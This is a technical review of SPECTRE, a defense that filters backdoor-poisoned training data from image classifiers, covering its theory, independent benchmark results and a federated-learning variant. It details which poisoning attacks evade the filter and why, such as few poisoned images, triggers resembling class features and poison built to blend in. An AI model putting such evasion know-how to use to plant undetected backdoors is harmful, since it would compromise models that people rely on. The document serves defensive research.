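The theorem needs a class with on the order of d²/p³ examples, where d is the dimension and p is the poisoned fraction. For 60 dimensions and 2.5% poison, that is about 230 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same rough count, estimating the covariance alone takes a fortieth as many, which is still far more than a CIFAR-10 class contains.

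The third assumption also fails on real data. In the one-pixel attack with 500 trucks, the poisoned representations varied more than the clean ones along many directions, yet SPECTRE removed all 500 trucks. So the conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary.

The proof also does not analyze the projection to k dimensions. Wang and colleagues describe that step as a way to save computation that matters less for the filter's performance. But Hayase and colleagues had earlier found that a moderate choice of k = 60 can make SPECTRE fail completely.

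### Why the poison share almost cancels out

The proof first shows that the top principal direction of the whitened data points toward the poison. The poison adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance along the line between the two means. The robust covariance estimate has an error of order p·log(1/p). Both quantities are proportional to p, so their ratio depends mainly on how δ² compares with log(1/p). If θ is the angle between the top direction v and the line between the means, then

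sin²θ ≤ C·(log(1/p) + ξ)²/δ⁴

for some constant C. Doubling the distance makes this bound sixteen times smaller.

The next step in the proof is to count the poisoned points below the cutoff along v, which survive the filter. For 2.5% poison, the cutoff is about 2.3 clean standard deviations from the clean center. If v points exactly at the poison and the poison's center lies right at the cutoff, half of the poison survives, however tightly packed it is. If the poison's center is 4 clean standard deviations away, about 4.5% survives when the poison varies as much as the clean data (ξ = 1), and about 0.03% when it has half the standard deviation (ξ = 0.25).

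Removing most of the poison doesn't guarantee that the retrained network is free of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues address this in a corollary about a two-layer network trained on well-separated clusters of data with early stopping. It requires the poisoned share of the training data to be at most 1/(4(L − 1)) for L classes, or 2.8% for ten classes. The corollary doesn't apply to SPECTRE's experiments, which used a 32-layer network trained without early stopping.

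### Two cases where other filters fail

Wang and colleagues also construct data that satisfy their assumptions but defeat the filter if it skips whitening or whitens with an ordinary covariance. The clean data have a large variance σ² in every direction except u, where the variance is small. All the poison lies at a single point some distance along u. This is the deer and trucks example with the long axis repeated in every direction but one.

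Without whitening, the top principal direction of the mixture depends on σ². As σ² grows, this direction becomes almost perpendicular to u, and the poisoned examples fall near the center of the clean data along it. The filter then deletes only clean points, so the poisoned share rises, as it did when the spectral signatures defense found none of the 125 poisoned truck images.

Whitening with the covariance of all the points gives every direction the same variance, so the top direction is effectively random. Wang and colleagues bound its inner product with u by 2/d. A random direction in d dimensions typically has an inner product of about 1/√d, or 0.13 in 60 dimensions, so their figure better fits the squared inner product, but the top direction is still nearly perpendicular to u. Ordinary whitening also keeps 2.5% poison within 6.4 units of the clean mean. With an inner product of 0.13,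 the poison is at most about 0.8 units out along the top direction, far short of the cutoff.

Using the squared norm instead of the top direction wouldn't help in this construction. The whitened poison has a squared norm of at most (1 − p)/p = 39, while clean points in 60 dimensions average 60, so the poison would look less like an outlier than the average clean deer.

Real poisoned examples, however, are spread out rather than concentrated at a single point, and that spread adds to their norm. This is probably why ordinary whitening still found about half of them in the ablation's smallest attacks.

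### How few poisoned examples can still show up

The theorem assumes a huge class. A rough calculation gives a better idea of what to expect from a class of CIFAR-10 size.

Suppose that the clean representations are Gaussian, that the defender whitens them with their true covariance, and that there are k = 100 dimensions and n = 5,000 examples. The true variance is then 1 in every direction, but a finite sample never shows this exactly. By chance, the largest variance in the sample comes out at about (1 + √(k/n))² ≈ 1.30 without any poison. Random matrix theory implies that the poison influences the top direction only if

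p(1 − p)δ² > √(k/n) ≈ 0.14.

Below this threshold, the top direction carries essentially no information about the poison. Above it, the angle θ between the top direction and the line between the means is given by

cos²θ = (1 − γ/s²)/(1 + γ/s),

where s = p(1 − p)δ² and γ = k/n.

The table shows the results of both formulas. The last column compares them with the eight attacks that Hayase and colleagues ran on the deer class at each poison count (three pixel, two wave and three clean-label attacks).

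| Poison count | Smallest visible distance δ | Angle θ if δ = 6 | Attacks in which SPECTRE removed most of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3 | 5° | 8 of 8 |
| 250 | 1.8 | 8° | 8 of 8 |
| 125 | 2.4 | 13° | 8 of 8 |
| 62 | 3.4 | 22° | 8 of 8 |
| 31 | 4.8 | 43° | 5 of 8 |
| 15 | 6.9 | Not visible | 0 of 8 |

SPECTRE's performance drops abruptly as the number of poisoned images falls, which is consistent with a threshold. With 62 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed at least 57 in every attack. With 31, it removed between 25 and 31 in five attacks and none in the three-pixel, two-wave and GAN attacks. With 15, it removed none in any attack.

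The agreement is suggestive but doesn't confirm the calculation, because nobody measured δ in these attacks. δ probably shrinks as the poison count falls, since a network that sees fewer triggered images learns the trigger less well. SPECTRE may also have searched the wrong class in some of the attacks where it found nothing, because Hayase and colleagues report that it reliably identifies the target class only when an attack succeeds more than 33% of the time.

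Assuming exact whitening introduces errors in both directions. Errors in the robust estimate make the poison harder to detect than this assumption implies. But SPECTRE computes the estimate from the same images it whitens, which cancels some of the chance variation and makes the poison easier to detect.

The attacks in which SPECTRE found no poisoned images were weak. The strongest of them used two waves and 31 poisoned images, and it succeeded 5.7% of the time without a defense. Of all the attacks with 31 poisoned images, the strongest used one wave and succeeded 32% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 28 of the 31.

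The calculation also suggests that SPECTRE has more trouble with larger classes if the attacker plants the same number of images. For a small share of poison, the condition is roughly

δ² > √(kn)/(poison count).

With 125 poisoned images, the smallest visible distance rises from 2.4 in a class of 5,000 to 4.2 in a class of 50,000. If the poisoned share stays the same, a larger class helps because chance variation shrinks. A smaller k helps in both cases, as long as the projection keeps the separating direction.

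### Poison that overlaps the clean data

Finding the direction of the poison isn't enough to separate poisoned images from clean ones if the two groups overlap along it. The table shows what happens when the defender deletes the 187 most extreme of 5,000 clean and 125 poisoned images along that direction. In this example, the defender knows the direction exactly and whitens perfectly, and the poison spreads as widely as the clean data.

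| Distance δ | Poisoned images deleted | Poisoned images left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 109 |
| 2 | 52 | 73 |
| 3 | 93 | 32 |
| 4 | 117 | 8 |
| 6 | 125 | 0 |

At 2.4 standard deviations, where 125 poisoned images just become visible, even this ideal detector would miss almost half of them. So with a few hundred poisoned images, overlap with clean images is the tighter limit. With 15, the problem is finding the right direction, because poisoned images 6 standard deviations out would be easy to delete if the defender knew where to look, but the top direction doesn't reveal them.

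Overlap may explain some of the failures with other pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the cases where no defense worked well, the network had merged the poisoned and clean representations in an earlier layer, leaving little difference between them in the layer that SPECTRE examines. They left testing this idea to further research. If they are right, a better covariance estimate wouldn't help, but using representations from an earlier layer might.

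### Clean data that don't look Gaussian

Whitening equalizes the variance of the clean data across directions but doesn't change the shape of their distribution. If the data are Gaussian in some direction, on average fewer than one of 5,000 clean images lies more than 4 standard deviations from the center. If they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, and have the same variance, about 31 do.

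With 125 poisoned images, a removal budget of 1.5 times the poison count allows 62 clean images to be removed along with all the poisoned ones. If the score gave two heavy-tailed directions as much weight as the poisoned one, clean images that are extreme in those directions could take up all 62 removals. The covariance filter makes this worse because it also treats these extreme images as contamination.

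Rare kinds of clean images cause a related problem. Suppose 125 of the 5,000 deer are unusual, perhaps because they stand in snow, and their representations lie 6 standard deviations out along one direction. The class also contains 31 poisoned trucks, 6 standard deviations out along another. Suppose also that SPECTRE keeps 60 dimensions and the robust filter treats the unusual deer as contamination, so whitening uses only the ordinary deer. The QUE score then gives the unusual deer's direction a weight of 54.6 and the trucks' direction about 2.8. The unusual deer score about 18 on average, the trucks about 1.9 and ordinary deer about 1, so all 46 images that SPECTRE deletes are genuine deer.

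If the filter accepts the unusual deer as clean, the result reverses. Whitening then shrinks the variance along their direction to 1, and the trucks have the largest excess variance. The outcome therefore depends on how the filter treats the two groups, and it has no information about which one the attacker planted. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, which assumes that the clean data form a single Gaussian.

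### Poison spread over several directions

The theorem also assumes that the poison forms one cluster. If it forms several clusters in unrelated directions, each direction has only part of the excess variance. Two groups of about 15 images in perpendicular directions would be roughly as hard to detect as a single group of 15, which SPECTRE never detected.

The measured effect is less regular than this. With 31 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 30 in the one-pixel attack, 25 in the two-pixel attack and none in the three-pixel attack. In the two-pixel attack, the images with different pixels probably share part of their displacement, perhaps because the network pushes all of them toward the same label. In the wave attacks, SPECTRE found 28 with one wave and none with two. Each result comes from a single trained network, so some of the difference may be chance.

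### Poison made to blend in

Attackers can make the representations of poisoned examples blend in with those of clean ones, and detectors of this family then miss most of the poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), the published version of the *Circumventing* study.

Later defense papers report much better results on such poison. *SCR* (2026), which proposes a detector based on how far examples depart from a clean reference, tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned in this way. SPECTRE removed 83.4% of the poisoned images and 0.17% of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000, that is 417 poisoned and about 84 clean images, for a total almost equal to the 500 images poisoned. The test therefore apparently set the removal budget to the true poison count, without the usual 50%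 margin. A larger budget might have caught some of the 83 poisoned images that remained.

The amount of poison probably explains part of the difference from the results of Qi and colleagues, which came from attacks with 150 poisoned images. In the calculation above, 500 poisoned images become visible at a distance of 1.3, while 150 become visible at about 2.2.

Some newer detectors removed more of the poison than SPECTRE in the same test. AGPD removed 97.0% with the same false positive rate. The new detector in *SCR* removed 98.6%, but also 3.57% of the clean data. That was 76 more poisoned images than SPECTRE removed and about 1,700 more clean ones. Four other methods removed less poison than SPECTRE, between 0% and 64%.

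Results on this kind of poison vary widely between papers. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector with certified guarantees, reports that the spectral signatures defense removed 83.6% of it and activation clustering 88.0%, with false positive rates of 8.2% and 9.3%. Qi and colleagues measured far lower recall for both defenses. The CT detector removed 86.7% of the poison in *RPP* and none in *SCR*. The 83.4% for SPECTRE could therefore change just as much under a different setup.

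Ordinary attacks can be hard to detect too. SPECTRE's lowest recall in *SCR* was 53.6%, on WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. The attack poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, which would make up about a third of the target class. Deleting 2,500 images from that class at random would have caught about a third of the poison. The theorem requires a small poisoned share, but the amount of poison can't fully explain the low recall, because SPECTRE removed 95.3% of the poison in another attack of the same size.

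Combining older detectors doesn't necessarily help. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) built a combined detector for medical images but did not test it on poison optimized to evade detection. In the one run the paper analyzes, deleting only images flagged by both methods removed less poison than using clustering alone, and the share of deleted images that were poisoned was no higher.

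## What did independent tests on image classifiers find?

Two groups have tested SPECTRE in detail on ordinary image classifiers, both while proposing their own detectors. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested it and 13 other defenses against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested it and six other defenses against seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

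Qi and colleagues propose a detector called *confusion training*, which trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that carry random labels. The random labels keep the network from learning what deer or trucks look like, but it can still learn the trigger, so the training images it still fits are flagged as possibly poisoned. ASSET trains a network to have a low loss on a small clean set while raising its loss on the whole training set. The two effects roughly cancel for clean images, but nothing offsets the increase for poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

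Confusion training and ASSET both need trusted clean images (2,000 and 1,000 by default), which SPECTRE's threat model rules out, so a defender without them can't switch to these higher-scoring detectors. The images also have to be truly clean. When Pan and colleagues put 10 poisoned images in ASSET's set of 1,000, its recall on a patch attack fell from 99.5% to 0.2%.

### The two test setups

| | Hayase and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
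|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Poison count on CIFAR-10 | 15 to 500 | 50 to 5,000 | 25 to 25,000 |
| Images deleted | 1.5 times the poison count | 1.5 times the poison count from each class cleaned, but at most half the class | 1.5 times the poison count in total |
| Classes cleaned | The highest-scoring class | The highest-scoring half of the classes | Several |
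| Clean images given to SPECTRE | None | Not stated | 1,000 |
| Runs per attack | 1 | 3 | Not stated |

Both independent groups gave SPECTRE the true number of poisoned examples, as Hayase and colleagues did. Pan and colleagues don't state how many examples they had SPECTRE remove, but nearly all their false positive rates match removing 1.5 times the true count. Neither group says whether it ran the original code or a reimplementation.

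### Attacks with wrong labels

On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues largely confirmed the 2021 results. The table covers their six ordinary attacks with wrong labels. Cells with three figures give results for spectral signatures, SPECTRE and confusion training, in that order.

| Attack | Poison count | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Attack success, no defense (%) | Attack success after retraining (%) |
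|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 150 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 4.2 / 2.0 / 1.0 | 100 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Faint image (Blend) | 150 | 91.8 / 100 / 100 | 4.2 / 2.0 / 1.6 | 93.5 | 7.3 / 2.4 / 1.6 |
| Computed patch (Trojan) | 150 | 18.0 / 100 / 100 | 4.5 / 2.0 / 1.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 / 1.7 / 1.7 |
| Different trigger per image (Dynamic) | 150 | 68.0 / 100 / 99.8 | 4.3 / 2.0 / 1.4 | 99.3 | 60.3 / 4.8 / 3.7 |
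| Invisible trigger per image (ISSBA) | 1,000 | 94.7 / 92.8 / 100 | 28.7 / 9.3 / 0.7 | 100 | 1.2 / 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 2,500 | 87.2 / 88.7 / 96.5 | 48.0 / 22.7 / 0.3 | 93.9 | 3.6 / 2.7 / 1.0 |

The four attacks with 150 poisoned images (ε = 3%) fall in the range where Hayase and colleagues found that an older defense, spectral signatures, fails. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all three runs of each attack, while spectral signatures removed an average of 18% to 100%, depending on the attack. The triggers also differed from those in SPECTRE's 2021 tests on mislabeled poisoned images, which used only pixels and waves.

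Qi and colleagues count a defense as successful if it brings the attack success rate below 20%. SPECTRE was the only one of the 14 earlier defenses to succeed against all eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and no attack's success rate exceeded 4.8% against it. This is strong evidence because the researchers were trying to show that their own method was better.

In the two attacks with 1,000 or more poisoned images, SPECTRE no longer had higher recall than spectral signatures, and its side effects were worse. Against the warping attack, it deleted 22.7% of the clean data, and clean accuracy after retraining fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. Confusion training deleted only 0.3% of the clean data and kept accuracy at 93.0%.

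The results of Pan and colleagues are worse for SPECTRE. Here the three figures are for spectral signatures, SPECTRE and ASSET.

| Attack | Poison count | Recall (%) | Attack success, no defense (%) | Attack success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 2,500 | 95.6 / 96.9 / 99.5 | 96.5 | 48.4 / 34.8 / 2.7 |
| Faint image (Blended) | 2,500 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 100 | 94.9 | 10.7 / 6.6 / 0.4 |
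| Slight warping (WaNet) | 5,000 | 0.6 / 1.0 / 90.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 / 100 / 1.9 |
| Invisible trigger per image (ISSBA) | 500 | 0 / 80.2 / 95.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 / 14.0 / 1.6 |

SPECTRE and spectral signatures had the same false positive rates for the faint image (2.6%) and the warping (16.6%). For the invisible trigger, SPECTRE's rate was 0.7%, compared with 1.5% for spectral signatures and 0.4% for ASSET.

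In the patch attack, SPECTRE removed 96.9% of the 2,500 poisoned images, but about 78 remained and the backdoor still worked 35% of the time. Pan and colleagues found that more than 30 remaining images were generally enough for a success rate above 30%. The 2021 abstract's claim that SPECTRE completely removes successful backdoors is therefore wrong for this attack. It is much more clearly wrong for the warping attack, where SPECTRE removed almost none of the poison.

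Pan and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images for two of the attacks. The table shows how many remained after spectral signatures, SPECTRE and ASSET.

| Poison count | Patch | Faint image |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 / 23 / 0 | 25 / 25 / 4 |
| 500 | 37 / 23 / 17 | 86 / 44 / 2 |
| 2,500 | 109 / 109 / 13 | 6 / 5 / 0 |
| 10,000 | 817 / 170 / 7 | 226 / 27 / 13 |
| 25,000 | 7,963 / 158 / 4 | 9,568 / 1,023 / 8 |

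With 25 poisoned images, SPECTRE found either two or none, which fits the results with 15 and 31 poisoned images in the original paper by Hayase and colleagues. With 500, it missed 23 in one test and 44 in another, while it missed at most 10 in the original paper's pixel and wave attacks on the deer class.

SPECTRE's low numbers at the largest poison counts are weak evidence of how well it ranks images for removal. With 10,000 poisoned images, the removal budget is 15,000. The target class contains those 10,000 images and at most 5,000 clean ones, so the budget is enough to delete the whole class. That would remove the backdoor but leave no deer images to train on.

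### Clean-label attacks

The 2021 paper reported perfect recall on nine clean-label attacks, all versions of the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues. Both independent groups tested that attack, and SPECTRE removed at least 99.8% of the poison each time. The table lists all the clean-label tests the two groups ran on CIFAR-10. The last figure in each group of three is for the detector that study introduced, either confusion training or ASSET.

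| Attack | Study | Poison count | Recall (%) | Attack success, no defense (%) | Attack success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Qi and colleagues | 150 | 58.7 / 100 / 100 | 99.8 | 54.2 / 1.6 / 0.9 |
| Label-consistent | Pan and colleagues | 500 | 80.2 / 99.8 / 96.2 | 100 | 10.6 / 100 / 1.2 |
| Faint wave (SIG) | Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 99.0 / 99.0 / 100 | 80.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.1 |
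| Sleeper Agent | Pan and colleagues | 500 | 87.6 / 99.4 / 96.6 | 76.7 | 3.1 / 0.9 / 1.1 |
| Narcissus | Pan and colleagues | 25 | 0 / 0 / 92.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 / 99.8 / 9.7 |

The 100% success rate after SPECTRE in the second row is almost certainly a misprint. Recall of 99.8% leaves one poisoned image out of 500, while spectral signatures left about 99 and still cut the success rate to 10.6%. The clean accuracy listed for SPECTRE, 94.7%, also matches the accuracy without a defense, so someone probably copied both figures from the undefended row.

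The sinusoidal wave attack and Sleeper Agent are clean-label attacks that weren't in the 2021 tests. SPECTRE removed at least 99% of the poisoned samples in both and brought the attack success rate below 1%, so its success on clean-label attacks isn't limited to the one family tested in 2021. Against the wave attack, however, it also deleted 13.3% of the clean data, compared with 28.6% for spectral signatures and 0.3% for confusion training.

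Narcissus contradicts the general claim because it keeps working even when its signature is too faint for SPECTRE to find. The truck-to-deer tests included no attack like this. Narcissus needs only 25 poisoned images, one in 200 of the target class, and works almost every time. SPECTRE removed none of them. By the rough calculation for a class of 5,000 images and 100 dimensions, the 25 images would have to lie about 5.3 clean standard deviations from the clean mean to have a detectable effect on the top direction.

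The small count may not be the only reason SPECTRE failed. The highest recall among the seven earlier methods was 12%, and Pan and colleagues attribute these failures to the trigger, which the attacker optimizes until it is as strong a feature of the target class as the class's real features. Several of the researchers behind ASSET also developed Narcissus, so they may have understood better than anyone else what a detector needs to catch it. That may have given ASSET an advantage, but it doesn't explain SPECTRE's failure.

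Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such cases are unavoidable, because nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the network then tended to classify any image with a hat as a cat. Some triggers exist without an attacker. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals makes a network more likely to classify them as deer. SPECTRE assumes that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's representations, and an attack whose trigger looks like a feature of the class can violate that assumption.

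### Traffic signs

Qi and colleagues' tests on GTSRB are the least favorable to SPECTRE. The table again compares spectral signatures, SPECTRE and confusion training. The wave attack is clean-label, and the other five use wrong labels.

| Attack | Poison count | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Attack success, no defense (%) | Attack success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 392 | 98.0 / 98.4 / 100 | 38.3 / 7.1 / 0 | 100 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
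| Faint image | 392 | 93.7 / 98.7 / 100 | 38.4 / 8.1 / 0.4 | 98.2 | 72.9 / 14.6 / 1.4 |
| Computed patch | 392 | 97.9 / 100 / 100 | 38.3 / 6.5 / 0.5 | 100 | 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Different trigger per image | 118 | 91.6 / 98.3 / 99.2 | 17.8 / 3.0 / 1.8 | 100 | 2.5 / 1.1 / 0.3 |
| Slight warping | 1,961 | 54.0 / 0 / 99.6 | 49.7 / 10.2 / 0.6 | 70.0 | 7.1 / 75.9 / 0.2 |
| Faint wave | 784 | 61.2 / 39.1 / 100 | 49.8 / 8.5 / 0.5 | 52.9 | 49.6 / 35.2 / 0.4 |

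SPECTRE did well against the first four attacks and deleted far less clean data than spectral signatures did. Against the warping attack, it removed no poison in any of the three runs. The largest GTSRB class has about 2,250 clean images, so nearly half or more of the images in the target class were poisoned. Even a random choice of images from that class would have included many poisoned ones, so bad ranking can't explain the failure. SPECTRE must have searched other classes every time, although it was allowed to clean up to half of the classes.

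Wrong target classes probably also explain an earlier disagreement. In the *Circumventing* study, by an overlapping team, SPECTRE cleaned only one class of GTSRB and removed no poison in three standard attacks at a poison rate of 0.3%. When it could clean more classes, it removed 98.3% of the poison at the same rate in the attack that uses a different trigger for each image. The team also changed the poison rate to 1% for the other attacks, so the two studies aren't a controlled comparison.

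In the wave attack, all 784 poisoned images come from the target class, so they make up at least a third of it. SPECTRE's recall had a standard deviation of 28 points across runs. Since spectral signatures and SCAn also removed less than two thirds of the poisoned images, the attack seems hard to detect for any method that looks for separate clusters.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the same poison rate can make up very different shares of the target class on different datasets. The later studies give the rate as a share p of the whole training set, while the difficulty for SPECTRE depends on how much of the target class is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* estimates that if the target class makes up a share q of the clean data, poison with wrong labels makes up about p/(q + p) of the images in that class. The table applies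 this formula to a poison rate of 1% and a class of average size.

| Dataset | Clean images per class | Poisoned images | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 500 | 9% |
| GTSRB | about 910 | 392 | 30% |
| ImageNet | about 1,300 | about 13,000 | 91% |

A robust estimator needs most of the data to be clean. If most of a class is poisoned, the estimator cannot identify the majority as the part to remove. A test on ImageNet with 1% of the data poisoned would therefore reveal little about how SPECTRE performs under the conditions it was designed for. Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on the full ImageNet dataset, and Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on a 100-class subset, but neither group ran SPECTRE there.

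Spectral signatures also gets worse at high poison rates. In the 2026 *Fusing* tests on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.934 at 1% to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%, where half the target class is poisoned. Those tests start at 500 poisoned images, so they don't cover the smaller numbers at which SPECTRE had its clearest advantage.

The studies also apply the removal budget differently. Hayase and colleagues delete images from one class, although *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes detection in every class as SPECTRE's original setting. Qi and colleagues clean half the classes, which raises the chance of including the poisoned class but also deletes more clean data. With 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, their version deletes about 2% of the clean data, compared with 0.2% when the *Circumventing* study cleaned a single class. Their stated rule doesn't fully describe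 what they ran. Against the attack with a different trigger per image on GTSRB, SPECTRE deleted about 1,290 images, but cleaning 21 classes under that rule would have removed at least 2,200.

Pan and colleagues' version of SPECTRE seems to spread one removal budget over several classes. In a test with four simultaneous attacks, each on a different class, it removed 94.6% of the patch poison, 98.9% of the faint-image poison and 84.2% of the poison with invisible triggers, but only 0.2% of the warped images. The original procedure cleans only one class, so it could not have removed most of the poison from three. The false positive rate was 26.5%, close to the 27.2% for spectral signatures.

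SPECTRE's recall on the warping attack was 88.7% for Qi and colleagues, 53.6% in the 2026 *SCR* comparison and 1.0% for Pan and colleagues. The budget probably explains much of this disagreement. In Qi and colleagues' test, SPECTRE deleted half the target class, so deleting at random would have caught about 50% of the poison, compared with about a third in the *SCR* test. In Pan and colleagues' test, SPECTRE deleted about 7,450 clean images, more than the target class contains, so many of its deletions must have come from other classes. The poison rate was also higher in their test, at 10% compared with 5% in the other two.

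The choice of network also matters. For one of the attacks designed to blend in, Qi and colleagues plotted the representations from a standard ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, and a ResNet-20, with 270,000. The poison separated much more clearly in the ResNet-18. With that network, SPECTRE removed 78% to 100% of the poison in the three attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, but none on GTSRB. Hayase and colleagues used a ResNet-32, which is small like the ResNet-20, so the larger network probably helped SPECTRE in the later tests.

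According to Qi and colleagues, data augmentation, such as random flips and shifts, can also make the poison separate more clearly. Hayase and colleagues used it in all their experiments, which may have made detection easier. Neither independent study ran SPECTRE with and without augmentation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Some of the disagreement is chance. Qi and colleagues ran each experiment three times. For spectral signatures on the label-consistent attack, the standard deviation was 34 points for recall and 40 points for the attack success rate after retraining, so a single run could have made that defense look nearly perfect or useless. SPECTRE's results varied much less on CIFAR-10. It removed all the poison in every run of the five ordinary attacks with 150 images, and its largest standard deviation for any attack on that dataset was about 10 points.

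Besides the 100% success rate, two other figures for SPECTRE in Pan and colleagues' tables look like misprints. Its false positive rate on the patch attack is listed as 0.28%, but the budget implies 2.8%. For the same attack, one table implies that 78 poisoned images remained, while another lists 109, the same number as for spectral signatures. The 100% figure matters most because it is included in SPECTRE's average. The paper gives an average attack success rate of 50.9% after SPECTRE and 52.1% after spectral signatures, which makes the two defenses look equally good. If the true figure for the label-consistent attack is about 1%, SPECTRE's average is about 37%.

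A shared benchmark could remove many of these differences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes SPECTRE among 32 defenses in one framework. Wu, Chen and colleagues warn that differing settings and hard-to-reproduce methods can lead to "misleading, biased or even false conclusions". But their overview lists a set of clean images among SPECTRE's inputs, although the original method needs none. Pan and colleagues also gave SPECTRE 1,000 clean images without explaining how SPECTRE used them. Results from such versions don't show how well SPECTRE works for a defender who has only the poisoned dataset.

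### Running time

SPECTRE takes little time compared with the training it depends on. Pan and colleagues measured the times on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and didn't include retraining on the cleaned data.

| Defense | Training the first network (seconds) | Detection (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1,800 | 63 |
| Activation clustering | 1,800 | 123 |
| SPECTRE | 1,800 | 137 |
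| ASSET | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Confusion training | 6,300 in total | |

SPECTRE's detection step takes about twice as long as that of spectral signatures but adds less than 8% to the training time. Pan and colleagues don't say how many values of k SPECTRE tried, and a full search would probably take longer.

Qi and colleagues didn't time SPECTRE, but they report 150 minutes for confusion training and 77 minutes for spectral signatures on the same dataset. On GTSRB, the times were 93 and 41 minutes. Spectral signatures took about 31 minutes in Pan and colleagues' test on the same type of card, so times from the two studies aren't comparable. Within each study, confusion training took two to three and a half times as long as spectral signatures.

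## Does it work beyond ordinary image training?

SPECTRE requires the defender to have every training image and its label. This isn't possible in *federated learning*, where many devices or organizations, called *clients*, train a shared model on data they keep private. In each round, a central server picks some clients, each updates the model on its own data, and the server combines the updates. The server has no images, so it can't delete poisoned ones, and a malicious client can keep training on triggered images over many rounds.

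Wang and colleagues built a defense called *shadow learning* for this setting. It can use any filter that separates malicious clients from honest ones, and they chose SPECTRE.

### Filtering clients instead of images

Each client averages the representations of its images with the suspected label and sends the server that one vector. In the experiments, the server picked 50 clients per round, which gave it 50 points. The first time it needs a filter, the server runs SPECTRE on these points, from the projection through the QUE scores, using an assumed upper bound on the share of malicious clients in place of ε. It then sets the threshold at the score whose rank is 1.5 times the assumed number of malicious clients, which is roughly the 11th highest score if the bound is 15%.

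In later rounds, the server reuses the principal directions, the robust mean and covariance, and the threshold. It recomputes only the weight of each direction in the score, and it drops every client that scores at or above the threshold.

Fifty points are very few to estimate a covariance matrix. Wang and colleagues kept 32 dimensions when they ran SPECTRE as a defense on its own, and a 32-dimensional covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries. If 15% of clients were malicious, their theorem would require about 300,000 clients per round, ignoring constants.

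Averaging probably explains why the filter can work anyway. In the main experiments, each honest client holds about ten images of the target class, while a malicious client holds ten poisoned images instead. Averaging ten images cuts the random variation to about a third but leaves the shift caused by the trigger unchanged. Poisoned images that lie 2 standard deviations from the clean ones overlap heavily with them, but once clients send averages, the distance grows to about 6 standard deviations.

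### Why the system trains two models

No filter catches every malicious client, and federated training can go on for thousands of rounds. Suppose 15% of the 50 clients are malicious and the filter misses one in twenty of them. After 1,200 rounds, the model will have received about 450 poisoned updates. Wang and colleagues call this accumulation *backdoor leakage*.

Stopping training early can help if few clients are malicious. When 3% were malicious, a model trained on handwritten digits reached 99% accuracy on clean images while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. At 25%, the model learned the backdoor faster than the digits. The filter is therefore meant to lower the malicious share enough for early stopping to work.

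A model that stops training early can't keep up with data that change over time, so the system uses two models. The main model trains continually on data from all clients, including malicious ones, and learns the backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, trains only on clients that pass the filter, and stops when its accuracy on the target class levels off. If the main model's accuracy on the target class later shifts by more than 2 percentage points, the server trains a new shadow model.

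At test time, every image goes to the main model first. If the main model predicts any label other than the target class, the system uses that label. If it predicts the target class, the system uses the shadow model's prediction instead. Suppose the attacker wants the digit 7 to be read as a 1. The main model labels a triggered 7 as "1", and the shadow model, which has barely learned the trigger, corrects it to "7". The backdoor in the main model does little harm because it can only cause predictions of the target class, which the shadow model always rechecks.

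If the server doesn't know the target class, it trains a shadow model for each candidate label for 50 rounds and computes the ratio of the average QUE score of clients above the threshold to that of clients below it. It then keeps the 20% of labels with the largest ratios (two out of ten). With 30% malicious clients, this always kept the true target if the server could rule out at least one label beforehand, and was somewhat less reliable if it could rule out none. A wrong guess does less harm here than in the original SPECTRE, which deletes genuine images from the wrong class, because the main model still trains on everything.

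### Attack success against other federated defenses

Wang and colleagues used a small black square as the trigger and compared their system with eight published defenses, including SPECTRE, applied in every round to a single model. The table shows attack success rates after continuous training. The third column gives the lowest rate among the seven defenses other than SPECTRE.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Best of seven others | SPECTRE alone | Shadow learning |
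|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (digits) | 15% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| EMNIST (digits) | 45% | 98.8% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 88.4% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 88.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 7.7% |
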